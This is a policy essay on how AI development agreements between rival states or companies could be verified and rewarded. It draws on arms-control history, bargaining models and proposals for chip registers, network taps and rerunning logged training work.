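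The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the problem because they needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. Spies could miss a small excess of tonnage, but that hardly mattered. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and conscription could raise soldiers quickly, so no interwar method of monitoring from a distance, as satellites later did, would have been good enough.

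Inspections could have worked, since Allied officials had supervised German disarmament closely after the First World War. Britain rejected them because they would have exposed its shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised to protect France from Germany, and ministers feared that the French would see that the promise was worthless. American officials worried about what Japan might learn of the defences in the Philippines.

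An alternative explanation is that governments wanted to restrict offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the conference transcripts and British cabinet papers. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

### Counting silos and scanning missiles

The missile-freeze talks of 1964 failed, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change mainly to spy satellites. In 1964 the Americans publicly demanded inspections, but many privately did not want Soviet inspectors either, because a visit might reveal details of warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences. By the time of SALT I, satellites made it possible to count launchers without visiting a site, but not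 to count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

This fits with the growing difference between missiles and space rockets described earlier, since better cameras help most when there is a visible difference to photograph. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of satellites, because the Soviet Union also had another reason to reject the freeze. In 1964 it had fewer weapons, and a freeze would have kept it behind.

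The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) are a better test, because the two sides changed the inspection terms while pursuing much the same limit. The missiles were small, and crews could move them at night on mobile launchers, so satellites alone could not verify a limit. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and at any missile-related site. Moscow refused, believing that inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons.

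As agreement came closer, US officials realized that under their own proposal, Soviet inspectors in the United States might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast-cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers devised a scanner for the factory exit that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. It could show whether a missile was banned while revealing little else about a permitted one. Inspectors gained permanent access to the exit of one production plant on each side, along with more limited visits elsewhere.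 Both governments understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations.

The bargain depended on both the scanner and confidence in it. American experts had to explain to Soviet negotiators how it worked. After the treaty took effect, the Soviets complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed.

Soviet leaders had also become less afraid of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. That discussion concerned conventional forces, but Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers began preparing proposals for missile inspections that autumn. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the military more than endanger the country.

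This change of mind makes the INF case less conclusive. Coe and Vaynman use what officials said and wrote to infer how dangerous each side thought inspections were. But officials who come to want a treaty for other reasons may also start to describe the risks as smaller.

### Where the model's assumptions matter

In the model, the monitor may miss a breach but never accuses an innocent state. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the nature of their results, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to keep, because a state may comply and still be punished. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each month, a state that fully complies has a 46% chance of facing at least one within a year. A power meter that often registers ordinary use of AI models as training would raise false alarms and make a deal harder to keep.

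The basic model also treats monitoring as free, on the grounds that inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. Vaynman's later *Enemies in Agreement* gives the expense more weight, noting that frequent inspections, extra satellites and permanently installed equipment cost much more than written reports. In the illustrative case, monitoring that costs 0.05 a period would use up 1 of the 4 units the deal saves. The slower builder would then need a 25% chance of detection instead of 15%.

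The assumption that periods are short matters most for AI. A period is the time the monitor needs to notice a breach and respond, so λ is the chance that the builder finishes before then. If λ exceeded about 51% in the example, even certain detection would not deter the builder. A group of governments that takes three months to investigate and agree on a response could not stop a 29-day run on ten thousand H100s.

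A limit on cluster size helps because it lowers λ. If sixteen H100s need five years to reach the training limit and the monitor can respond within a month, λ is very roughly 1/60. With the other numbers unchanged, the reward for compliance would then deter the builder without any detection.

The main version of the model has only one builder, but the United States and China could both develop a forbidden capability. Coe and Vaynman also prove results for a version in which both states can arm. They find the same basic conflict between detection and security, but the value saved has to outweigh both states' temptations. For two states like the slower builder, with S still at 4, the required chance of detection rises from 15% to about 47% for each. For two states like the faster builder, no amount of detection would be enough. A real deal between two builders would prevent two build-ups, so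 it might save more than 4, in which case the required chance of detection would be lower.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state reveals a new weapon as soon as it has one, in order to bargain with it, which fits some AI capabilities badly. A government that found a new way into its rival's networks would probably keep it secret, because the rival could close the gap once it knew. That government could then break the deal and still receive its benefits, so more detection would be needed than the inequality implies.

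### Domestic politics as a rival explanation

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic disputes over verification were hard to settle because more inspection was dangerous. If inspections had carried no security risk, both countries could have accepted whatever level the most sceptical group demanded. Many earlier writers blamed the shortage of arms control on domestic politics, arguing that hawks in the US Congress and military demanded better verification than any Soviet government would grant. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagreed about the quantities in the inequality, chiefly how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much it would matter.

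The reply works if some level of inspection would have satisfied the sceptics. It is weaker against opponents who want no agreement and use verification as an argument. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how both sides used this fact. Opponents of a ban assumed that the trick would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and what would happen to a country caught trying it. Both sides had technical evidence, but this evidence could not settle how much remaining risk was acceptable.

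*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), likewise concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both at home and abroad. They advise people working on AI not to plan around the worst case. The inequality supports that advice up to a point, since a deal can hold with imperfect detection. A government that insists on ruling out every conceivable breach will ask for access that the other side can't safely give.

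Vaynman later gave domestic politics a larger and more hopeful role. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes governments less sure of their old judgements, so a previously hostile government may risk an agreement if it comes with heavy monitoring. In 1987 Washington was unsure what Gorbachev's new leadership wanted, while Soviet advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. These doubts help explain why the two governments tried again when they did, but the earlier theory better explains why they abandoned inspections at any time and place.

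### What monitoring a data centre would give away

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this conflict to the possible US–Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what work they are doing. The answers would also show how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its military or intelligence agencies. They could reveal how a company organises its most valuable industrial process, too.

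Less detailed reports can still reveal sensitive information. A series of short confirmations that each run was within the limit would show how often a laboratory starts a new run, and a record of chip failures would show how reliable the country's equipment is. A rival's analysts could combine these facts with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. They could also store the data and reanalyze it years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what its rival might eventually work out as well as what the rival can see now.

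Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system's technology and procedures should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, instead of relying on inspectors to ignore what they see. The inspected party should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He would have a technical body test how much information leaks when a monitor asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The INF scanner did similar filtering for a missile in a canister, and the later discussion of declared sites covers devices that might do it for chips. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown that filterability is possible for frontier AI against a determined state.

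The missile scanner had a simpler job because it measured a physical difference between two objects. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it would escalate a conflict or disobey an order. This is a serious objection to rules about how military AI behaves. It is a weaker objection to a compute limit, which concerns chips and electricity, although the monitor must still find out what the chips were doing.

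NIPP (2026), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, objects more broadly that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapon that states can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries are competing over the chips, factories, skilled people and energy behind it. Chips and factories can be counted, so this doesn't rule out verification. But limiting them would also restrict profitable civilian work, which would reduce what the parties gain from a deal. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of economic loss. They note that governments between the wars could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but the damage to their economies might well have been too great.

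Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts its data, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Better monitoring technology may not resolve this conflict, because AI tools that help a monitor find a forbidden run can also help it extract secrets from the same records. This could move the parties from the upper row of the table above to the lower one. With fast development, the workable range of 50% to 85% would then disappear.

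An outside inspectorate could tell each party only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman list this as one way to ease the conflict, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. The parties could also keep inspectors away from the most sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where weapons-related explosives tests had reportedly taken place. Coe and Vaynman defend this as a limit that Iran could safely accept. An AI agreement could exempt military data centres in the same way, but a party could then carry out a forbidden run at any exempt site with enough chips.

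Even perfect filtering would not give both countries a reason to sign. Daley expects mutual warning to appeal to them only if neither believes a short lead in AI would become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be permanent would lose by giving its rival warning, so it would need an offer worth more than the lead to sign.

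## Deciding what to offer an actor that could build the capability

A country can benefit from a dangerous capability without building it, because rivals who believe it could succeed may compensate it for holding back. An agreement must offer the country at least what it would gain by building the capability, minus the expense and risk of the attempt. Otherwise the country has no reason to sign, however good the verification is.

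### The price of holding back

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, worked out this offer for nuclear weapons. In his model, a rising state and its rival bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end, and the rising state can pay to build the bomb and then demand more.

In Spaniel's model, such deals can work because the rising state keeps the option of building. If the concessions stop, it starts to build, and both sides lose the saving they had been sharing. *Bargaining over the Bomb* recounts that Spaniel set out in 2009 to prove that President Obama's offer of concessions to Iran could not work, because he thought strong states had no reason to reward weak ones.

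Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The rising state would get 30 without the weapon and 50 with it, but building it would take resources worth 8. Ignoring the time that building takes, the rising state should accept any offer of 42 or more, and its rival should prefer any offer below 50 to facing an armed opponent. The range between 42 and 50 exists because an agreement saves the resources that building would use.

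Sometimes the rival doesn't need to offer more than the 30. If building cost more than 20, the rising state would not build. If the rival could credibly threaten to attack as soon as building began, the threat would be enough to prevent it. But this second result assumes that nobody can build in secret, as the political scientist Phil Arena notes in Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012). An AI agreement can't rely on that assumption.

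Cheaper weapons do not always help the state that could build them. If building cost only 1, the rising state would demand at least 49, and its rival would save almost nothing by paying. In a 2016 talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel argued that making weapons more expensive to build often benefits both sides. The cost of building a given AI capability is falling because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute required. AI powers may therefore have to base a deal less on saving money and more on avoiding danger.

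Spaniel also explains why some states build even when a deal would suit both sides. A state may expect to lose the ability to build, after which its rival would have no reason to keep making concessions, so the state builds while it still can. A rival that is unsure how capable the state is may also make a low offer and accept some risk that the state will build. This second problem is serious for AI, because outsiders may not know what a laboratory's internal models can do.

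### How detection lowers the price

Coe and Vaynman's inequality covers secret building, and rearranging it gives a price. Let R be the reward, meaning how much better off the builder is under the deal than after being caught and punished. The smallest reward that deters cheating is

R = (−k + δλ[W − V]) ÷ (δ[λ + τ(1−λ)])

In the earlier example, the monitor can offer at most S = 4, the value the deal saves. The builder would have W = 14 if armed and V = 6 if caught, and the slower builder has λ = 0.15.

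If the monitor has no chance of detecting the project before it succeeds, the required reward is 1.04 ÷ 0.1425, or about 7.3. Giving that much would leave the monitor with 6.7 of the total of 20, less than the 10 it would get from an arms race, so no offer works.

Being armed is worth 8 more than being punished, and the only deduction is 0.7 for the effort of secret work, which leaves the 7.3. The builder loses nothing by waiting, because it keeps collecting the reward while it works.

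| Chance of detection per period | Smallest reward, λ = 0.15 | Smallest reward, λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 15% | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.3 |

An offer above 4 exceeds the value the deal saves the monitor, so a more generous offer can make up for weak detection only up to that point. For the slower builder, raising detection from zero to 15% reduces the required offer by 3.4, while raising it from 50% to 100% reduces it by only 0.8. A government with very poor monitoring should usually improve its monitoring before raising its offer. Even perfect monitoring doesn't reduce the required offer to zero, because the builder may finish before anyone can respond.

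### Threatening to build and promising not to

Several states have stopped just short of nuclear weapons and used their position to bargain. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, calls the ability to build such weapons nuclear latency and measures it by how quickly a state could turn its technology into a weapon. In the 1960s Japanese leaders discreetly linked their country's nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then controlled. In 2003 Libya gave up its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions and better relations.

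Threatening to build a bomb gives a state little leverage unless it can also convince others that concessions will end the danger. Volpe argues that as a state gets closer to the bomb, its threat becomes more frightening but its promise to stop becomes harder to believe. He concludes that a state is in the best position to bargain when it first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb.

Before that point, others can stop the programme too easily. In 1975 South Korea had contracts with France for a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium, but neither was operating. The United States threatened to reconsider the entire security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the plant. After that point, the state has to dismantle more to be believed. It also faces more resistance at home from scientists, officers and officials whose budgets and careers depend on the programme.

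Volpe's cases can't show how often latency brings rewards, because he chose governments that openly used their programmes to bargain and left out others, such as Iraq, Argentina and Brazil. He also classes North Korea's 1994 promise as strong while listing four weaknesses in the deal that contained it, which suggests he may have judged the promise by whether a deal followed. His later book, which New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"* summarises, finds the same trade-off in Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

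The nearest AI equivalent of a plant that makes bomb material is probably a large stock of chips and a staff who know how to train frontier models. A government with both can make a credible threat, and it can still visibly give something up by placing the chips under monitoring or sending some of them abroad. Once it has trained a forbidden model, however, it could hand over the weights and secretly keep a copy. An offer is therefore most likely to secure real restraint if it is made before the forbidden training run, even if the threat looks less urgent then.

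### Which terms survive a breach

A good term is one that others can withdraw if the recipient cheats and that does not help the recipient cheat. Few terms do well on both criteria.

| Term | Can others withdraw it after a breach? | Does it help the recipient cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Only the instalments not yet paid | Yes, because money buys chips and expertise |
| Delivery of chips | No, unless the supplier can disable them | Yes, directly |
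| Remote use of chips or models | Yes, almost at once | Somewhat, if the provider can't see what users do |
| Shared benefits, such as new medicines | Future benefits only | Very little |
| Stake in a joint project | Partly, since members keep what they have learned | Yes, because it trains their staff |
| Reciprocal limits | Yes, but resuming work takes time | No, though a secret lead is worth more when others have stopped |
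| Threats | The threatening state carries out the threat | No, but they may encourage hiding |

If an offer includes access to computing, the form of that access matters a great deal. A shipment of ten thousand chips would give the recipient most of what it needs for a secret training run. If the provider instead kept the chips and rented out remote access, it could cut off that access within minutes. The provider would still need to watch for forbidden work, and it would learn something about the customer's research, which may make the customer reluctant to rely on the arrangement.

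Sharing the benefits of AI has a nuclear precedent. The IAEA's statute directs the agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. These aims are in tension. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) quotes the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 US study, which held that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy depend on the same industry and technology. The article nevertheless concludes that energy programmes seldom led to weapons.

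The overlap can be just as large in AI, depending on which benefit the parties share. A government could share a vaccine designed with AI, a portion of the tax revenue from AI companies, or the use of a medical model that stays on its own servers. None of these would help the recipient much with a forbidden training run. Weights or training methods would help a great deal, and the government could not take them back after sharing them. The safest benefits may also be the least persuasive, since a government that wants to lead in AI will not see vaccines as a substitute.

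A joint project would let its members take part in frontier development, but the country hosting it could seize the equipment. The planners of 1946 faced this problem with atomic plants. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* recounts that they doubted an international authority could defend its plants by force, and proposed spreading them among nations so that a country seizing the plants on its soil would gain no advantage. Spreading data centres among the members of an AI project could work in a similar way. It would do less to prevent theft of the project's weights, because a member could copy them without taking over a building or alerting anyone.

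Reciprocal limits are the most natural term between rivals, because each gives the other the restraint it wants. If one party cheats, the other can easily end its own limits, but it may have trouble catching up. If the honest party needs three months to reassemble its staff and restart training, the cheat gains those three months on top of the time it worked in secret. The parties could reduce this delay by allowing each other to keep research teams and chips ready under monitoring, but that would shorten breakout time for everyone, including a cheat.

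Volpe expects that allies can settle with a single large payment, because they trust each other and continue to cooperate in other ways. Adversaries have to proceed in small steps, with each payment following a verified action.

### The 1994 agreement with North Korea

The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea tested several of these terms. North Korea had a reactor at Yongbyon whose used fuel contained plutonium, and a plant for extracting it. In June 1993 North Korea's negotiator offered to promise never to make nuclear weapons if the United States stopped threatening his country. He warned that North Korea would otherwise extract enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

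Volpe describes a year of deadlock. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without inspectors present. When the inspectors arrived, they found that the work was going twice as fast as expected and was destroying the evidence of how much plutonium the country had already made. American officials considered bombing Yongbyon. The US commander in South Korea told President Clinton that a full-scale operation could succeed but would cause a million casualties and a trillion dollars in damage.

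A visit by former president Jimmy Carter revived the talks, and the two governments signed an agreement that October. North Korea promised to freeze Yongbyon, seal the separation plant and eventually dismantle it, stop building two larger reactors, and send its used fuel abroad. In return the United States promised:

- heavy fuel oil worth about $50 million a year
- modern light-water reactors worth about $4 billion, of a type less suited to making bomb material
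- fewer economic and political restrictions
- a formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons

The Americans could withhold most of these benefits if North Korea cheated. North Korea had to halt its declared nuclear work before receiving the first oil shipment, and the largest benefits were due only years later. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Senate that if North Korea backed out in the next several years, it would have gained little beyond some oil and help with storing fuel, while its nuclear programme would have made no progress. The oil did help the regime, however, by filling gaps in its military economy.

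IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze at the declared sites. The agreement did not restrict work on missiles or bomb design. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium production until near the end of the process, so it could have kept a secret stock or plant in the meantime.

The reward was also likely to lose its value. Once the oil had stabilised the regime, or the regime had found another supplier, North Korea would have less to lose by breaking the deal. Meanwhile, it would keep its frozen plants until the deal was almost complete. Victor Gilinsky, a critic of the agreement, argued in 1997 that this left the United States open to repeated threats to restart the plants.

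In 2002 North Korea was found to have a programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had been likely to detect cheating with plutonium at Yongbyon but much less likely to detect enrichment elsewhere, so the deal left a gap that a careful cheat could exploit.

It's harder to say whether the United States made a bad bargain. At the promised rate, eight years of oil would have cost about $400 million, far less than the war that Clinton's advisers feared, but North Korea ended up with the bomb. That outcome is strong evidence against relying on checks at declared sites, but weaker evidence against paying, because nobody knows what North Korea would have done without the deal.

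An AI agreement could repeat two of its weaknesses. Sealing chips in the country that owns them would let that country threaten to restart them, as freezing Yongbyon did for North Korea. And access to a leading AI model may be valuable today but worth very little in two years, when the recipient may have an equally good model of its own. The parties would need to update such a reward regularly, or the recipient would have less reason to comply.

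### What the leader and the laggard each want

The United States leads in AI and China follows, so they would want different things from a deal. Because the leader has a higher λ, a laggard must offer it more in exchange for restraint. The laggard has little technology to offer, but it can offer its own restraint, so that the leader need not fear being overtaken, and concessions in other disputes.

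The laggard benefits mainly from the leader stopping, but it may also want chips or access to models so that it does not stay behind permanently. Those terms are hard to offer now. According to VOA, President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China, and experts do not expect the two governments' AI talks to cover technological cooperation. Reciprocal limits would require less sharing, though they would still need monitoring that reveals something about each side's progress.

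American analysts disagree about whether a larger US lead would help. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour extending it, partly to buy time for managing risks and partly to increase US leverage in negotiations. The bargaining model gives them some support, because a laggard that is less likely to succeed can demand less for holding back. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. A larger US lead might weaken that belief.

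The opposite view is that a larger American lead would remove China's reason to sign. Spaniel's first explanation for failed deals shows how. If China expected export controls to end its chance of building advanced AI, it would also expect the United States to stop honouring the deal once that chance had gone. It would then do better to build while it could. Spaniel's book makes a related argument about the Soviet Union after the Second World War, when the United States was too exhausted to threaten a preventive attack but might have been able to later. A larger lead would also give the Americans more to lose by stopping.

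The two views are partly about different things. A large but stable lead should reduce what the United States has to offer China in return for restraint. But if China expects the lead to keep growing, it will find American promises less believable, and this problem remains even if China would accept a smaller offer. To benefit from a larger lead, the United States would have to bind itself to terms that continue after China has lost its leverage.

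This conflicts with the advice to choose terms that are easy to withdraw. If the United States alone can cut off a benefit, it is protected against a Chinese breach, but China has no protection if the United States changes its mind. An outside body could hold money or chips and release them according to the verifier's findings. Both governments would have to trust that body, though they currently have trouble agreeing on much smaller matters.

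Weisiger (2024) explains in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government which seems eager for arms control, for instance by asking for talks, invites its rival to demand concessions in unrelated disputes. Other states and international organisations can help by calling for talks so that neither rival has to ask first, though Weisiger thinks their influence is limited.

### Companies and conditional restraint

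A company would mainly need compensation for the revenue and market position it would lose by not building the capability. A government has more ways to influence a company than to influence another state. It can offer contracts, tax relief or permission to operate large data centres, and withdraw these from a company that cheats.

Fist and colleagues propose that the US government decide in advance at what point automated AI research would become severely dangerous. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, and they want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.

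Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows why that condition matters. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

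An unconditional pause gives competitors an advantage without requiring anything of them. A company can avoid this by pausing only when it is well ahead, but that makes a pause unlikely when it may be needed most. If three companies are about level and each has set this condition, none of them will pause. Each company must also judge its own lead, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the lead is small.

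The change is therefore some evidence that companies need reciprocal limits, though it could also reflect commercial pressure on one company. Under a reciprocal limit, each company would pause if its main competitors did, and an outsider would check all of them. This would require detection similar to that in a treaty between states, because a company that paused while another secretly continued would fall behind. A government could make the bargain easier by paying part of the cost of the pause or by penalising a company that refused to join.

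### Does paying for restraint reward threats?

Rewarding one actor for not building a capability can teach others that threats are profitable. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) quotes a 1975 assessment in which the CIA predicted that more states would exploit their ability to build nuclear weapons. Over the next four decades, Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia all threatened to build them unless the United States met various demands. Such threats are a real danger, although these cases don't show that earlier rewards caused later threats.

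The danger is smaller where building is expensive. Volpe notes that states rarely take on costly nuclear programmes just to have something to trade away. AI differs because developing it is profitable in itself. A government has reason to buy chips and train researchers even without a reward, so withholding one would do little to discourage it. But a reward could still encourage it to go closer to the limit than it otherwise would.

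An agreement can reduce this incentive by giving the same benefits to every party that stays below the limit, including those that never threatened to cross it, so that no party gains by looking more dangerous. This costs more because some of the money goes to countries that would have complied without it. A capable country may also reject the standard offer as too small. Paying early also helps, since a new programme is cheaper to buy out and has fewer defenders at home.

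### What if the builder fears the capability too?

Some governments may need little persuasion to give up superintelligence, because they would fear losing control of it. In the running example, this fear lowers W, the value of success. If the builder sees a one in four chance that success leads to a disaster that leaves it with nothing, W falls from 14 to 10.5, and the full reward of 4 is enough to deter the slower builder without any detection. If it puts the chance slightly above one in two, it needs no reward.

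Fear of losing control deters a builder only as much as the builder itself believes the risk is real. A government that trusts its engineers may think the chance of disaster is one in fifty while its rival thinks it is one in two. This fear is also less likely to deter work on narrower capabilities. A government that wants an AI system for cyberattacks may consider it dangerous only to other people.

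A state that fears superintelligence in general may fear its rival's version even more. It may need no payment to stop, but it will want strong evidence that its rival has also stopped.

Governments do not yet behave as if they were this afraid. Weisiger observes that the danger of nuclear war became vivid to Cold War leaders only with the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he doubts that later false alarms made them much more willing to negotiate. On AI, McGuire thinks the limited results of the US–Chinese summit in September 2026 may already be close to the most that current relations allow. Drafters who count on shared fear to sustain an agreement would be relying on a fear that neither government has yet shown.

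## Checking declared chips and training runs

Suppose two rivals have banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and one of them has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The operator says the site runs existing models for customers and trains a few small ones within the limit. At the 40% utilization used earlier, these chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, which is about a tenth of a month's work. Inspectors therefore have to account for nearly everything the chips do.

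Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six layers. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use added devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so an agreement that used several would still work if one failed. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

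### Counting and tagging the chips

The verifier first records each chip's identity, owner and location in a register, and inspectors later check a random sample of chips against it. Baker and colleagues propose repeating these checks from the factory until the owner destroys the chips, perhaps with cameras recording between visits. This inventory shows that the chips have not gone to an undeclared site, but not what they compute.

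A list of chips reveals how much computing power a site has. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than a log of the work the chips do, because a rival can't use the list to copy a model. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors can already visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a register of chips as a near-term possibility that needs engineering but no basic research. Tags that nobody can copy will take longer to develop. One candidate identifies a chip by tiny variations left by manufacturing, but its security needs more study.

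Between visits, a chip could help confirm its own location. A trusted server nearby would send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is close to the server. The same paper cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

### Recording the work without reading it

The operator logs which chips ran which program, the model and data used, and the output. The log contains the operator's most valuable secrets, so the verifier can't simply read it. But if the operator kept the only copy, it could rewrite an entry after learning that the verifier wanted to see it.

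A cryptographic commitment lets a verifier detect whether an operator has changed its records. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or find a second file that produces the same string. The operator sends the verifier the hash of each entry as soon as the work is done. If the verifier asks for an entry months later, its hash must match the one sent earlier. A match proves that the operator has not changed the entry since then, but the entry may have been false from the start.

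For training, the log can include regular snapshots of the model's weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which software built into the chips would save and hash these snapshots automatically. A verifier could then check whether the declared program and data turn one snapshot into the next. According to the paper, such proofs of training still need research.

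Network taps provide a record that the operator does not write. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a tap on the cable between a group of servers and the outside world. The tap would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibres would give the operator an identical copy of the tap's output, so the operator could recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. Both sides could check the splitter with a microscope.

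Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use network taps, and Cankaya wants to build the system from existing parts for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. The version that two hostile states could rely on still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it. Guards and sensors would also have to make sure no data left the servers by another route.

Training is harder to tap than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so only the link that carries requests and answers needs a tap. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange results over much faster internal links. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping all of these would mean redesigning networking hardware that is proprietary or packaged with the AI chips. The taps also need either unencrypted traffic or the key to decrypt it.

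### Rerunning a random sample

After the operator commits to the log, the verifier picks entries at random. The operator supplies the model, inputs and settings for each entry, and a separate computer repeats the calculation. For a training run, the computer repeats the training between two snapshots. A match shows that the declared work produces the declared result.

If a fraction p of the log's segments is false and the verifier reruns n of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is

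1 − (1 − p)^n

If the verifier reruns a random 1% of all segments, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of catching at least one false segment if there are 100, and a 95% chance if there are 300. The number of reruns needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the length of the log. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the verifier needs about 300 reruns if 1% of segments are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

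With one segment per chip per hour, the data centre in the example produces 7.2 million segments a month. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 694,000 of them. If the operator had logged these as something else, a verifier who reran 30 segments at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for existing models, the verifier would need to rerun about 310 segments for the same chance.

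Small thefts of hardware are harder to find this way. If 16 of the 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 1,700 places in the racks for a 95% chance of noticing.

The rerun figures all assume that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results it never computed, and that verifiers would need further tests to catch this. If a rerun exposed a false segment only half the time, the 63% would fall to 39% and the 95% to 78%. More reruns would not help against a kind of forgery that always passed.

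An honest operator's results may also fail to match, because chips round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits. A verifier has to tolerate small differences to avoid accusing honest operators, but this tolerance could let some forged results pass. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce results exactly if the operator records the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. He demonstrated this for a small language model, using an emulator he had not yet made efficient.

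Hardware faults would still cause occasional mismatches. If one honest rerun in 10,000 produced a mismatch, a verifier doing 3,000 reruns a month would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the usual causes of error beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Rerunning a segment requires the model's weights, which no company wants to give a rival government. Harack and colleagues propose equipping data centres with devices built only for verification. A separate data centre, which both sides had checked, would run the private calculations and release only the agreed results.

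Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of a small site like this. The verifier would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the results. The operator's side would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search people as they leave. A "pass" or "fail" reveals very little about a model with billions of weights, though many well-chosen tests could reveal more. The same site could run safety tests on a declared model if the agreement required them.

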